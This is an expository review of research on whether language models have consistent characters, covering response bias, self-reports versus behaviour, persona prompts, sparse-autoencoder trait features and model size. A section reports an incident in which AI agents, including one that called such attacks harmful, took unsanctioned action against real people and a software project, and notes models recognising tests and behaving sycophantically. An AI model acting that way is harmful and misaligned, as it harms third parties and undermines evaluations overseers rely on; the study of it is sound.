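Suppose two models answer one question on a scale from 0 to 6 under three personas. Model A averages 1, 3 and 5, and its repeated answers within each persona have a spread of 0.1. The squared deviations from its overall mean of 3 are 4, 0 and 4, which average 8/3, so S is √(8/3), or about 1.63, and R is 1/0.1 = 10. Model B averages 2.8, 3 and 3.2, with a spread of 1.0. Its squared deviations are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, so S is about 0.16 and R is 1. Model A is both steadier within a persona and more changeable across personas than model B, so the two qualities are not opposites.

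An intraclass correlation (ICC) would not show how much the personas differ, because it measures only the share of variance that lies between them. That share is 99.6% for model A. It would be exactly the same for a third model with model B's averages and a spread of only 0.01 within each persona, even though that model's personas barely differ.

Noise can also inflate S, because it does not fully average out over ten answers. With ten repeats, model B would typically appear to have an S of about 0.3, nearly twice the true figure. Costa and colleagues don't subtract this inflation, but its effect on their results is small because they set the temperature low.

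R depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. If z(n) is the model's raw score for answer n, the probability of that answer at temperature T is proportional to exp(z(n)/T). Suppose a model is choosing between 3 and 4, and its raw score for 4 is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 it answers 4 about 73% of the time, which gives an R of about 2.3. At 0.1 it almost always answers 4, and R is about 148. As the temperature approaches zero, R grows without limit. Comparing models is therefore only meaningful at the same temperature, and preferably at several. Costa and colleagues compared five OpenAI models at several temperatures and found that their ranking by R did not change over the range tested.

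R measures a form of repeat consistency, and S measures how far a model's answers follow an instruction to be somebody else, so neither measures cross-situational consistency. A novelist would want a high S in a writing assistant, but S doesn't measure whether the model's default character would change without such an instruction.

### Answers that follow the form of the question

Many consistency scores come from questionnaires, and a model can answer these consistently without having the trait being measured. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Some items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things" for neuroticism), and others are reverse-keyed,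 meaning that agreement indicates less ("I keep my cool").

Let F be a model's average answer to forward items, G its average answer to reverse items, and m the midpoint of the scale. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait as m + (F − G)/2. They estimate the response bias, the tendency to prefer one end of the scale whatever the item, as (F + G)/2 − m. On a five-point neuroticism test, a model that answers 4 to everything gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. It would look neurotic (4) if the test had only forward items and calm (2) if it had only reverse items.

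If traits explain most of the differences between respondents, F and G should correlate negatively. The correlation was between −.69 and −.82 in people for the five traits, but between .61 and .81 in models. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents, where ρ is this correlation, or 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Five of the models gave the same number to every item.

The share of the differences between models that comes from bias would also be high if all the models had the same strong traits, because only bias would then distinguish them. But most of the models clustered near the middle of the trait scale, so that is not the main explanation. This is a serious problem for studies that infer a stable character from consistent answers. Across 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, the models' answers agreed most when nearly all items were scored in the same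 direction, and the agreement fell to about zero when items were evenly split between the two directions.

The order of items or answer options can cause a similar error, where a model answers the same item differently in another position. Costa and colleagues avoid item-order effects by asking each question separately, and Yu and colleagues shuffle the answer options. Meyer and colleagues asked questions both separately and in sequence, with the options in both orders, and the pattern of bias remained.

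Prompt wording can also distort the measurement, and researchers can estimate its effect separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures how much answers vary across ten random repeats, across 30 versions of the prompt, and between models. If rewording the prompt changes the answers as much as swapping the model does, the differences between models mean little. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more items, wordings and repeats reduces the error from those sources, but not the error from using only one temperature or scoring method.

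Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate a survey about advertisements for a clinical trial. With fixed personas, five of the six effects they checked went in the same direction as in the real survey, but none did after they added one sentence about the advertisement's theme.

Trhlik and colleagues found that context mattered more than wording. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose between countries on questions such as which has better vibes. Changing the writing task produced a significant shift in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. Chance alone would produce 5% at the usual significance threshold, so temperature had no clear effect.

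Changing the whole method of asking is a harder test. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five methods, including forced choices and exchange rates, to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Only 12% of the variance between models was common to the methods. The models' rankings of the outcomes had a reliability of .35 across the five methods, and Hung estimates that reaching .80 would take about 38, which agrees with the Spearman-Brown formula. Some disagreement is legitimate, because a forced choice and an exchange rate don't measure quite the same thing, but a preference found by only one method is still weak evidence of a trait.

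Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and languages. Across paraphrases and related questions, large models were about as consistent as the 165 people they surveyed. However, a model that always put half its probability on "yes" and half on "no" would score as perfectly consistent on their measure, despite favouring neither answer. This may partly explain why base models seemed more consistent than fine-tuned ones.

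Refusals can also be mistaken for consistency, since a model that refuses ten times out of ten has no spread in its answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* therefore marks the spread as undefined if a model gives fewer than two valid answers. Hung excluded three models, including Claude, from his main analysis because they gave too few usable answers.

### Answers that suit a test

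Balanced items do not detect socially desirable answers. A model that describes itself as calm because that is the approved answer will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", just as a calm person would. Meyer and colleagues point out that their calculation attributes such answers to the trait. Flattering scores on every trait are a warning sign, and a gap between the model's answers and its behaviour is a stronger one.

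A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Its behaviour would then differ between tasks that look like tests and equivalent tasks that look like ordinary work. Meyer and colleagues found less response bias on personality questionnaires (0.30 on average) than on tests of risk-taking (0.51), and suggest that the training data contain more about personality questionnaires. If so, a good result may partly reflect familiarity with the test. Larger models probably recognise more tests, which could produce a false trend with model size.

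A bare question is itself an unusual situation, so leaving out all context does not solve the problem. When Trhlik and colleagues asked the question without a writing task, all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average across the contexts.

Some items in human questionnaires also don't apply to a model. "I like to go to parties" has no obvious meaning for a program without a body or a social life. Yu and colleagues' situations have the same weakness. A model that reports more anxiety after being told it is unemployed may be describing how a person would feel, in which case the change measures its knowledge of people. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or whether these tests cannot detect them.

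### Separating size from everything else

Most studies include too few sizes per family to establish a trend. Costa and colleagues studied 15 models in seven series of two or three, and used each model's rank within its series to measure size. This gives only eight steps between consecutive models, and one of them, from DeepSeek V3 to V3.1, is a move to a newer version rather than a larger model.

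Comparing models from different developers gives more data, but the models then differ in training recipe as well as size. In Meyer and colleagues' study, the ten commercial models had about half the response bias of the open ones (0.23 against 0.48). Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models had only slightly less bias, and the difference was not significant for any trait. The commercial models' lower bias may therefore come from something other than size.

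The choice of statistic can also create a trend. Trhlik and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B as the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most, based on how many significant shifts context produced in each model. But in their experiment on how models rank 50 outcomes, the average shift was 2.7 places for the small Llama model and 2.6 for Claude, even though only 12% of Llama's shifts were significant, against 33% of Claude's. One explanation is that noisier answers make real shifts harder to detect, so counting significant results would make a noisy small model look stable.

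A sound test of how model size affects consistency across situations would need several model families, each with perhaps six sizes that share their training data and post-training recipe. It should also include pairs such as Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which Hung chose because they share a base model and differ only in post-training. Comparing the models in each pair would show how much post-training can affect consistency at a fixed size.

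The situations should differ in kind, such as a chat and a work report, and the scores should be based on what the models do. Even the smallest model must be capable of the tasks, or its failure to notice a bug, for example, will be counted as dishonesty. The tasks should also be hard enough that the models sometimes behave badly, because otherwise there is no variation to explain. Some tasks should look like ordinary use, so that researchers can check whether the models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers should run each task in several wordings, several times, and at more than one fixed temperature, so that they can subtract the noise. They should then report averages, ranks, profiles and refusals separately for each model size.

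Collecting enough answers for such a test is feasible. Six sizes in each of four model families, with eight situations, 20 tasks per situation, five wordings and ten repeats, would require 192,000 answers at each temperature. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million decisions. Suitable models are harder to find, as none of the series that Costa and colleagues tested had more than three sizes.

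## Whether a model's traits predict what it does in other situations

A questionnaire is the easiest way to learn about a model's character, but the answers are only useful if they predict what the model does in other situations. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They gave 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a questionnaire on self-regulation and one on the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low moods). The models then did tasks adapted from experiments on people.

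To measure risk-taking, the researchers told the model that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them, then had it decide how many of 32 cards to turn over. For sycophancy, they gave it a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then presented the dilemma again with a user who disagreed and checked whether the model changed its answer. For social bias, they had it pair names typical of different groups with words such as "good" and "bad". For honesty, they asked it factual questions, half of them involving invented things, and had it rate its confidence twice. They compared the first rating with the model's accuracy, and the two ratings with each other.

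About 24% of the links between a questionnaire trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the answers and the behaviour were at least somewhat related. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in people, such as more self-regulation going with less risk-taking, and chance would give 50%. Qwen3 235B was the only model that clearly beat chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

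This is weaker evidence against traits than it looks, because much of the analysis compares runs of a single model under different settings, and such runs have no lasting differences to correlate. Even if a model's self-description and behaviour were both perfectly steady, the correlation between them across these runs would be about zero. A model could also have steady traits that correlate with each other differently than people's traits do.

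Another of their experiments avoids the first problem by creating large differences on purpose. Han and colleagues used three styles of prompt to tell models to be agreeable or self-controlled, then tried to predict from a model's scores whether it had received the prompt. Each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the agreeableness prompt by between 37 and 81. An extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied those odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. Risk-taking was no better at predicting the self-control prompt. The prompts changed the models' self-reports but hardly changed their behavior.

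Post-training may make this gap harder to notice. When the researchers compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions, the fine-tuned models' answers varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. A developer who saw only the questionnaire results would conclude that training had made the model's character more consistent.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Several of the same researchers later considered whether they had asked the wrong questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that an act is best predicted by the intention to perform that particular act. They asked the model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47,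 while broad traits rarely correlate with it above .20.

One study tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Each model answered a questionnaire and did a task under 27 combinations of settings. The questionnaire had two versions that described opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The model did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a fresh one, where it couldn't see its earlier answers.

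Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted a model's behavior about as well as they predict people's, with an average correlation of .40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The Big Five still did not predict behavior. Only three of 88 correlations were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from what was expected.

Moving the task to a separate conversation affected the four behaviours very differently. The last column of this table is a rough calculation, explained below, from the two columns before it.

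| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same conversation | Self-report with behaviour, separate conversations | Self-report across the two arrangements | Behaviour across the two arrangements | Rough ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 | .60 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 | .71 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 | .31 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 | 0 |

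Two measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If we take the repeat correlations as reliabilities, the ceiling for honesty is √(.81 × .45), or about .60. The observed correlations for honesty and implicit bias are close in size to their ceilings. Sycophancy has a ceiling of zero, because the behaviour did not repeat at all.

The main difference between the tasks is whether the behaviour stays the same when the questionnaire is not in the model's context. Training had largely fixed the models' implicit bias, and nothing in the conversation changed it much, but their sycophancy depended on what they had just read. In Qwen3 235B, sycophancy correlated at −.96 between the two arrangements, so the model was most sycophantic with the questionnaire in the context under the same conditions that made it least sycophantic without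 it. Noise would have produced a correlation near zero. Kocielnik and colleagues think that asking a model to evaluate a policy tends to make it adopt that policy. If so, the .47 for sycophancy came from the questionnaire influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

The correlation for implicit bias was negative. The more strongly a model stated an intention to categorise people without bias, the more stereotyped its pairings were. The researchers compare this with people who try hard to suppress a bias they have. A stable negative correlation is useful for prediction, but only to someone who knows it is negative.

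Honesty is therefore the only task with a substantial positive correlation in both arrangements, and the researchers call even this result provisional. A few models account for most of the correlation that remained. With all tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

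Giving the models 30 detailed character descriptions to play made their self-reports steadier from one conversation to another in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but it did not make those reports better predictors of behavior overall. The correlation between self-reports and behavior fell from .53 to .38 for honesty and rose only to .09 for sycophancy. None of the nine models without a positive correlation gained one. A company that gives its chatbot a persona could easily end up with a bot that describes itself differently but acts much as before.

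### One personality in four conversations

Assigned personalities affect behaviour in some tasks. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave an agent a prompt describing one Big Five trait at a high or low level. An extraverted agent, for example, was described as "energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic". The agent then talked with a partner agent that had no assigned personality. In separate conversations, the two made small talk, argued over a refund, and agreed on an order for rescuing five artworks from a museum fire. In a fourth, the agent comforted a partner who had, for example, failed an exam again.

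The agents' choice of words hardly depended on the conversation. Positive emotion words made up about 10% of the text from agreeable agents and 5% from disagreeable ones, with almost the same figures in the angry refund dispute as in small talk. How often the two agents reached agreement depended much more on the task.

| Trait in the prompt | Refund dispute: high, low | Artwork rescue: high, low |
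| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 0%, 0% | 90%, 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10%, 0% | 50%, 60% |
| Extraversion | 10%, 20% | 80%, 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20%, 0% | 90%, 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0%, 10% | 90%, 30% |

Every rate in the table is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per cell, so a gap of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance. With ten conversations on each side, a gap as large as 90% against 30% would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the table contains ten comparisons, so the probability that at least one shows such a gap by chance is higher.

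Agreeableness still affected behavior in the dispute, even though agreement rates were low. When almost nobody reaches agreement, a trait has little variation in those rates to explain, as with people in strong situations, but the effect was visible in how much agents conceded. By the end of the dispute, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund they first asked for, while disagreeable buyers had mostly given up less than 10%. In the rescue task, where the partner's opposite ranking was 12 points away from an agent's original ranking, agreeable agents moved 6 or 7 points and disagreeable agents moved less than 3.

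Han, Kwon and Gratch see this as the kind of flexible personality that Whole Trait Theory describes in people. Their results also limit what can be concluded from *The Personality Illusion*. In that study, a prompt to be agreeable barely affected whether a model switched sides on a dilemma. In Han, Kwon and Gratch's study, a similar prompt made an agent concede several times as much. One likely reason is that their prompt used words such as "cooperative", which come close to describing a concession. An instruction may change behaviour that it comes close to describing, but have little effect on behaviour that is linked to it only by a theory of personality.

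### Places, events and irrelevant details

Another way to test a trait is to ask the same questions under different circumstances. Yu and colleagues did this with a questionnaire, using six places and six life events, and found the largest changes after bad news. When they told GPT-4o mini it had been through a divorce, its extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales that run to 60. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14. Gemini 2.0 Flash reacted more to good news, and its extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points after a marriage or a new relationship.

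These changes in self-description are small compared with the effect of an assigned personality. GPT-4o mini scored about 55 for neuroticism when it was instructed to have a high level and about 14 when it was instructed to have a low one. A divorce then lowered the high score by 2.65 points and raised the low one by 6.17, which left them still more than 30 points apart.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that life events often move models' traits ten times as far as people's, but that comparison is unreliable. It rests on coefficients that are hard to reconcile with the changes in points, since Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for divorce is only 0.07.

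In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) borrowed their method from situationist experiments like the one with the dime in the phone booth. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a story about a picnic or a foul smell. They put one before each moral question and measured how the probabilities of the model's answers changed. They tested the stories on GPT-4.1 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

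On dilemmas where either choice breaks some moral rule, the stories shifted the probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. On 687 clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by about 30 points.

Most of that drop in Llama came from putting any story at all before the question. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the moral choice by at most 9 points in any model. Tone mattered far more when models judged other people's conduct. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B would call an everyday action wrong by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 compared with a neutral one. The stories also shifted verdicts on longer dilemmas from a Reddit forum, but not in a consistent direction.

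Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering did not substantially help either. In one case, it reasoned that an earlier experience might have put the user in a bad mood, which might influence their decision. This suggests that the model was partly predicting what somebody would do after a bad experience, when the question was which action to choose. The effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, so the figures for small models shouldn't be applied to the strongest ones.

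The framing of a question can change a model's answer. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three open models about moral scenarios, framing each scenario in three ways while keeping the ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, the same. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of these contradictions may be reasonable, because the three versions stressed slightly different moral tensions.

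### An internal direction for a trait

Observing behaviour can't show whether similar responses in different situations have a common cause inside the model. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for such causes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates this state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in which the state can change.

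For each trait, the researchers generated 500 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair began with the same situation but ended with opposite reactions. For example, before a presentation to a new team, one speaker is overwhelmed with worry and the other remains composed. Because the situation is the same, a feature that is active for only one of the sentences probably reflects the reaction rather than the topic.

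A feature became a candidate if it was active in at least 20% of one set of 500 sentences and in at least 80 fewer sentences of the other set. The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the conscientious sentences and 31 of the others. When all the sentences were reworded, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature does not depend on particular words. The neuroticism feature was less robust, and rewording changed its counts from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101.

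A feature can track a trait without influencing what the model does. One candidate was active in 88% of conscientious sentences and 10% of the others, but strengthening it hardly changed the model's answers. The researchers therefore tested each candidate by adding it to the model's internal state:

h′ = h + α·φ·w

Here h is the original state, w is the feature's direction, and φ is the feature's highest activation during the autoencoder's training. A positive strength α pushes the model towards one end of the trait, and a negative α towards the other. Zhang and colleagues looked for features that changed the model's free-text answers as the trait would predict.

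They then applied the chosen features in a separate set of situations, where a user asks for advice and the model picks one of several options. The table gives the share of choices that reflected a high level of the trait.

| Trait | α = −1 | No intervention | α = +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
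| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The feature for neuroticism had a large effect, but the one for openness had almost none. A persona prompt worked much better for openness, moving the share between 40% and 62%. At least 94% of the model's answers stayed coherent and usable under every intervention with these features. A cruder method, which adds the average difference between high-trait and low-trait states, left only 14% to 28% of answers usable for neuroticism.

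The same features changed the model's performance on a wider test of social abilities. Pushing towards agreeableness improved anger management and ethical competence relative to pushing the other way, but it hurt some tasks that call for self-direction. Extraversion improved expressive skill but worsened detail management. Neuroticism weakened rule-following and, more surprisingly, improved the capacity for social warmth. Zhang and colleagues say that these patterns match research on people. This is encouraging, but some matches are easy to find afterwards when there are many abilities and a large literature to compare them with.

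This is the best evidence here that a model has something like a broad trait, because one internal direction can influence its choices in many situations. But the researchers applied the same intervention in every situation, so some of the consistency came from the intervention itself. A model could have a direction for agreeableness but activate it strongly in small talk and hardly at all in a dispute. To find out whether a model's default character is consistent, researchers would have to measure how strongly it activates the direction in different situations without intervening.

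### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

The gap between what a model says and what it does is more serious when the model can act. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a routine cyber evaluation of AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes some of the agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an analysis of why one of the agents, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked a real software project.

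When the institute reran the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model about the attack separately, its answers often described attacking as harmful, so ignorance of right and wrong is a poor explanation for the attacks.

Anthropic found two recurring problems in its investigation of related incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The first problem would make the two answers less contradictory, because a model could judge that attacking a real person is harmful and still treat a particular person as part of a test, even after being told otherwise. If the second problem is the explanation, the model puts the task ahead of its judgement that the attack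 is harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

One scenario with safety filters off isn't enough to estimate how often a model would, in ordinary use, take an action it had called harmful. But it does show that asking an agent whether an action is harmful is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

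Character training may contribute to the gap if it works mainly in the kinds of situation it covers. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a remark in a statement of research priorities, not a measured effect, but it comes from the company that trains Claude. Such narrow effects would help explain how Claude Fable 5 could be so honest about being an AI in chats and still overclaim in its file reviews.

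### No traits, or if-then profiles?

This evidence could mean that models have no traits, only a habit of describing themselves as if they did. *The Personality Illusion* leans toward this reading and contrasts models with people, who have goals and fairly consistent internal states. Alternatively, models may have if-then profiles, as Mischel proposed for people.

We can decide this by checking whether the differences between situations recur. Mythos 5 repeatedly attacked in the task and often condemned the attack when asked separately, which is an if-then profile, though an undesirable one. The implicit bias results also fit, since the models' stated intentions and their stereotyped pairings were both fairly repeatable but conflicted with each other. The text-writing experiments by Trhlik and colleagues fit too, because each model responded to particular formats in its own way.

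Sycophancy better supports the view that models lack traits, at least for that behaviour, because a questionnaire was enough to reorder it completely. The small models' moral choices also support this view. A model has little disposition to help an injured person if a dull story about getting ready for work can noticeably change whether it would help.

Counting "after reading a dull story" as another kind of situation, as a defender of profiles could, would make the idea of a profile empty. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same answer whenever it sees exactly the same text, so if every text is its own situation, every model has a perfect profile. A profile explains something only if it uses broad kinds of situation, such as disputes or status reports, and predicts behaviour in new cases of the same kind. The summer camp study met that standard, but none of the experiments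 on self-reports, personality prompts or moral distractors tests a model's behaviour in this way across several kinds of task.

On present evidence, if-then profiles fit the larger models better, while the case for no traits is strongest for small models and for sycophancy. Weak broad traits like those in people also remain possible, because comparing runs of the same model can't reveal lasting differences between models. Even a reliable profile would only support predictions about kinds of situations that someone has already tested. For example, a model that behaves well in chats and coding reports could still behave badly in an untested situation, such as negotiating a contract.

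## How the default character changes with model size

Few of the studies described so far compared enough model sizes to show whether larger models have steadier characters. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called PERSIST to examine whether larger models describe themselves more consistently. Their paper, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, was published in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference.

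The models rated 71 statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Of these, 44 came from a Big Five questionnaire and 27 from the Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers mostly set the temperature to zero to limit random variation, and tested 250 question orders and 100 wordings. The order mattered because each model could see its earlier answers.

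The abstract reports 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters, but the methods section lists 29 models with up to 671 billion, including two Claude models of unknown size. Six of the 29, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, were used only in the experiments on reasoning. That leaves 23 models for the size trends, and only four of them have 50 billion parameters or more. Just one, Llama 3.1 405B, has more than 400 billion.

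### Steadier and more flattering answers

As size increased, the models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic, manipulative, narcissistic and callous. Their answers also varied less when the question order changed. Both trends were clearly significant. Larger models were no more certain of their individual answers, so they may just have been less affected by what came before each question.

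The standard deviation of repeated answers still exceeded 0.3 points for the largest model, which Tosato and colleagues consider substantial instability. A model that answers 5 nine times in ten and 4 the tenth time has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. But a model could also average 0.3 by giving the same answer every time on 85% of the questions and swinging between 1 and 5 on the rest, which would be much more worrying. The researchers warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could show up as sudden shifts in behaviour, but with a standard deviation of 0.3, such answers are less than one point from the mean.

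The researchers acknowledge that the fall in variability may also be partly an artefact of the scale. If a model's average answer to a question is μ, the largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 5 is √((5 − μ)(μ − 1)). This is about 1.73 for an average of 4 and about 0.87 for an average of 4.8. A model that gives more extreme answers about itself therefore has less room to vary, even if its character is no more stable. Comparing models on questions where their average answers match would remove this problem.

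Some of the larger models' average trait scores fell outside the usual human range. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models come closer to human moral preferences. Across 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 21% smaller distance from those preferences. The two findings are compatible because most people prefer better conduct than they would honestly claim for themselves.

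Rewording the questions caused about as much variation as reordering them in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, but significantly more in the four larger models. Perhaps larger models respond to small differences in meaning between supposedly equivalent wordings. Reordering may also have affected them so little that rewording looked worse by comparison.

Some questionnaire items written for people don't suit a language model, so the researchers adapted many of them. For example, they replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects". The adapted questionnaires produced about as much variation as the originals, so the unsuitable items don't explain the instability.

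Reasoning made the answers more variable in most cases. Tosato and colleagues, who tested this at a temperature of 0.6, suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and so reaches a different answer. This is plausible, because a reasoned answer follows a long series of random choices, whereas a direct answer involves only the random choice of a digit. Reasoning also made many of the models more certain of their final answers, as one would expect if those answers followed from the arguments they had just written.

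### Earlier answers steady large models

Seeing earlier questions and answers made small models much less consistent and large models more consistent. The result for large models has a p-value below .001, but it mainly applies to the four large models tested. The researchers used a signed-rank test, which cannot give a p-value below .125 for four models if each counts once, so they must have counted something smaller, such as individual questions.

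*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. It gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire, both one item at a time and as a continuing conversation. It varied the temperature, the instructions, the item wording, the answer wording and the answer order, with three versions of each. The table shows how often a Llama model gave an item the same score in all three versions, averaged over these five kinds of change.

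| Model | Each item alone | Earlier items and answers visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52% | 54% |

The larger Llama models are noticeably more consistent than the smallest, as Sandhan and colleagues conclude, but in conversation the 70-billion-parameter model was much more consistent than one almost six times its size. The 70-billion model comes from a later release, so training may explain the difference. The ranking also depends on the kind of change. When each item was given alone, the 70-billion model gave matching scores for 88% of items when the temperature changed but only 13% when the instructions changed.

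A model can become more consistent in conversation by copying its earlier answers. To test this, the researchers falsified the conversation history to show a model choosing the neutral option, C, for every earlier item. Normally the models chose C for only two or three of the 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. The two GPT models copied the false answers less, but their personality scores changed the most when the researchers moved from single items to a real conversation. Within each setting, their scores were fairly repeatable.

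Older results by Ward and colleagues show that greater ability can make a model's character either more or less consistent. In one experiment, they gave models ten earlier answers, some harmful and some harmless. GPT-4 was about equally harmless whatever the earlier answers were like, while the older model davinci tended to imitate them. In a second experiment, with long records of untruthful answers, only GPT-4 became less truthful. The researchers suspect that the other models weren't capable enough to pick up the pattern.

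Another test measured whether models consistently aim to help. If a model suggests a painkiller for a headache and then learns that the user has already taken one, it should suggest something else that would help. Larger models in each family did this more reliably, but a small model could be just as inclined to help and still fail because it didn't follow the change in the situation. A test of logical consistency between beliefs found no clear trend with size, and Claude Instant 1.2, a small and early model, did best.

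### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They had models attempt the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all the questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

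The coding tasks show how the measure works. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence on this test is therefore

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A weak model that passes a hard test 10% of the time scores .10, and a better model that passes it half the time scores .50. The better model counts as more incoherent because it passes more often. Over many tests, error-incoherence is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails more often. It falls only when a model stops making occasional mistakes and is left mostly with those it makes every time.

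The researchers gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters two multiple-choice tests, one of general knowledge and one of science. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and on easy questions their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the rise was noisy.

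Multiple-choice tests need a more complicated formula, but the researchers got similar patterns from a version based on squared errors. The same explanation probably applies, at least in part. A large model rarely slips on easy questions, so most of its remaining errors there are ones it makes consistently. On hard questions, it is moving from always wrong to sometimes right, which would be an improvement even though it looks like growing incoherence.

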